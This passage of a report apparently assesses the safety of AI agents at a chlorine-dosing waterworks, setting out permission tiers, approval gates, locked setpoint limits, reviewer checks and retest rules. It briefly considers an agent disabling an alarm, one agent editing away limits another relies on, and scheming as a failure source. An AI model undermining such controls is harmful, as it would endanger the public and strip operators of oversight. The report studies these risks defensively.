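| Protections the agent cannot alter | Alarm and trip | Gate, alarm and trip | Limits in the controller, alarm and trip |
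| Integrity needed | None, provided the summary replaces no other check | Gate misses at most 1 dangerous edit in 9; SIL 2 trip with a test every six months | Limits fail at most 1 time in 10; no more than one change a day; same trip |
| Target security levels | Mostly SL 2, with a one-way conduit from the plant | Mostly SL 3, with no conduit to the controllers or the SIS | SL 3 for identity, permissions and integrity, with one conduit for one value |
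| Permissions | Read a copy of the logs | Edit a copy of the project; a person loads it | Write the chlorine target, within limits |

The main risk with the log summaries is that people come to depend on them. If an operator reads a summary instead of watching the alarm panel, the waterworks can no longer claim a PFD of 0.1 for the alarm, even though the agent has changed nothing in the plant. The waterworks should therefore forbid staff to substitute a summary for an alarm, a test or an inspection. With that rule, summarizing logs is the easiest task to justify. In their survey of agents for computer networks, Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for read-only assistance and diagnosis, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or carry out actions.

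The calculation with the gate applies when the agent drafts code. The agent works in its own zone on a copy of the project. The gate checks its edits in the conduit to the engineering zone, and an engineer loads the approved block. Most targets match the engineering zone's SL 3. The waterworks would also apply one SL 4 requirement, a second approver, to blocks that affect dosing.

A live setpoint change has an immediate effect, but it is easier to limit because it is a single number. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change setpoints on a real test plant that dries air for industrial rooms. Every command had to pass through one piece of software, which checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently changed something in the plant. The software also limited the size of each step and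 the total change, both per hour and overall, and required a wait between changes. It then wrote the value, read it back to confirm, and recorded the command.

The waterworks could allow targets from 1.8 to 2.4 milligrams per litre, changed once a day in steps of 0.1. Even with the outdated solution strength, a target of 2.4 would produce a dose of 3.0, below the trip limit of 4.0. The lower limit protects against untreated water. The limits must be in a part of the controller program that no drafting agent can edit. Otherwise, one agent could remove the protection that another depends on.

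The number of commands matters as much as their size. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerously out of range and the limits fail to stop one in ten of those. With one command a day, this adds

365 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.04 overdoses a year

which fits within the allowance of 0.1 a year for the agent. With one command an hour, it would add almost 0.9. But a plant that uses the agent for both drafting and setpoints has only one allowance. The gated edits already use all of it, so the waterworks would have to make fewer edits, improve the gate or test the trip more often.

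The agent's authority should also depend on the plant's condition. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that may only advise, systems that may propose corrections for a person to approve, and systems that may propose actions within a fixed operating range. Authority can narrow during an episode, for instance when a sensor becomes unreliable, but never widens on the basis of a request in the model's output. The paper also counts holding, verifying and passing the decision to a person as valid actions. If the analyser drifts, the waterworks' agent should lose its right to change the target, and a recommendation to wait should count as a good result.

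### Changes that reopen the assessment

RobotCorp's safety claim applies only to a particular model version, a set of permissions and the software around the model. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it into the product until the agent has passed the tests again. Koch lists a wider range of changes that can make earlier evidence out of date, including changes to requirements, tools and hardware. The waterworks could use the following rules.

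| Change | What the plant repeats |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model or its hidden instructions | The planted-fault tests, with faults typical of the new model; until then the agent only proposes edits |
| The agent gets a new tool, data source or permission | The list of actions, and every step that depends on it |
| The plant changes the pump, the analyser or the chlorine solution | The specification, the simulation, the gate's rules and the trip calculation |
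| Someone changes a requirement or a gate's rules | Every approval that relied on the old version |
| The agent makes many more edits or commands than planned | The frequency calculation |

The plant doesn't have to repeat everything after each change. A new model does not affect the analyser's calibration, for instance. But if nobody knows what a piece of evidence depends on, Koch would widen the retest rather than assume nothing has changed. With a hosted agent, these rules work only if the supplier announces model changes.

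### Routine approvals, guessed frequencies and lost benefits

An engineer who has approved 200 correct edits is likely to read the next one less carefully. RobotCorp's answer is to have two people review every safety-relevant change. Neither reviewer can be the engineer who prompted the agent, and neither sees the agent's explanation during the first reading. Barrett and colleagues also plan a trial, not yet run, to measure how many faults reviewers catch with and without the explanation, and whether they catch fewer as they review more changes. Because the trial's results and most of the other evidence were missing, the team stopped asking whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent and asked only whether it should keep investing in the controls.

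A plant should therefore give human approval no credit until it has measured how often reviewers catch faults, and it should keep measuring. It can do this by mixing planted faults into the reviewers' normal work, as long as a separate mechanism keeps those faults out of the controllers. If the gate's miss rate rose from one in nine to one in three, the agent would add 0.3 loop failures a year instead of 0.1. Ordinary failures would bring the total to 0.4, and the plant could expect 10⁻⁴ severe overdoses a year, twice the tolerable frequency. Automatic gates should run before human review, so that reviewers can concentrate on the few edits that need them.

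The frequencies are largely guesses, and some would take years to check. If the waterworks found no dangerous fault in the agent's first 50 edits, it could rule out only that more than about 6 percent of edits are dangerous. A 6 percent share would mean six extra overdoses a year instead of 0.9. The required level is sensitive to such errors. If total loop failures were 0.3 a year instead of 1, the trip without a gate would need SIL 2. At 3 a year, it would need SIL 3, with a PFD a third as high as at 1 a year.

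The choice of protections depends less on the guess about how often the agent errs. If the agent can disable the alarm, demands on the trip rise about tenfold whether the agent errs once a year or once every five years, so removing that access is worthwhile in either case. The case for a physical limit depends even less on the guess. A key switch could hold the pump to 20 litres an hour except when staff disinfect repaired pipes, and that limit would cap the overdose however often the agent erred.

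Writing the guesses down also lets other people challenge them. RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The team never derived this figure, but divided it equally between harm with and without human malice, and then again between scheming and honest mistakes. The waterworks' figures are rough too, but each has a stated source or assumption, and the engineers can replace it when they have better data.

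The evidence from live operation is fairly encouraging that agents can still be useful under tight limits. In Joo and Kim's test plant, the agents brought the controlled value into its target band in 12 of 14 runs, with every limit in force. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios when no agent intervened. With agents whose actions had to pass a check, it stopped in only five to eight for three of the four models, and those agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. The agents could not bypass any of the plant's 11 safety functions. The dollar figures depend on assumed prices, and each study covered only one process, which in the second study was simulated.

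Neither study measured the benefit of an agent that drafts code behind a gate. Much of the cost comes before the first edit, when engineers write specifications, build a simulation and collect the interlock rules. This kind of knowledge engineering is the largest cost of deployment, according to the tutorial on fault-tolerant control, although a plant does most of it only once. A company with 40 similar dosing stations could spread the cost across all of them. A small waterworks that changes its dosing program twice a year might spend more on the gate than the agent would save, in which case it would do better to use the agent only for reading logs.
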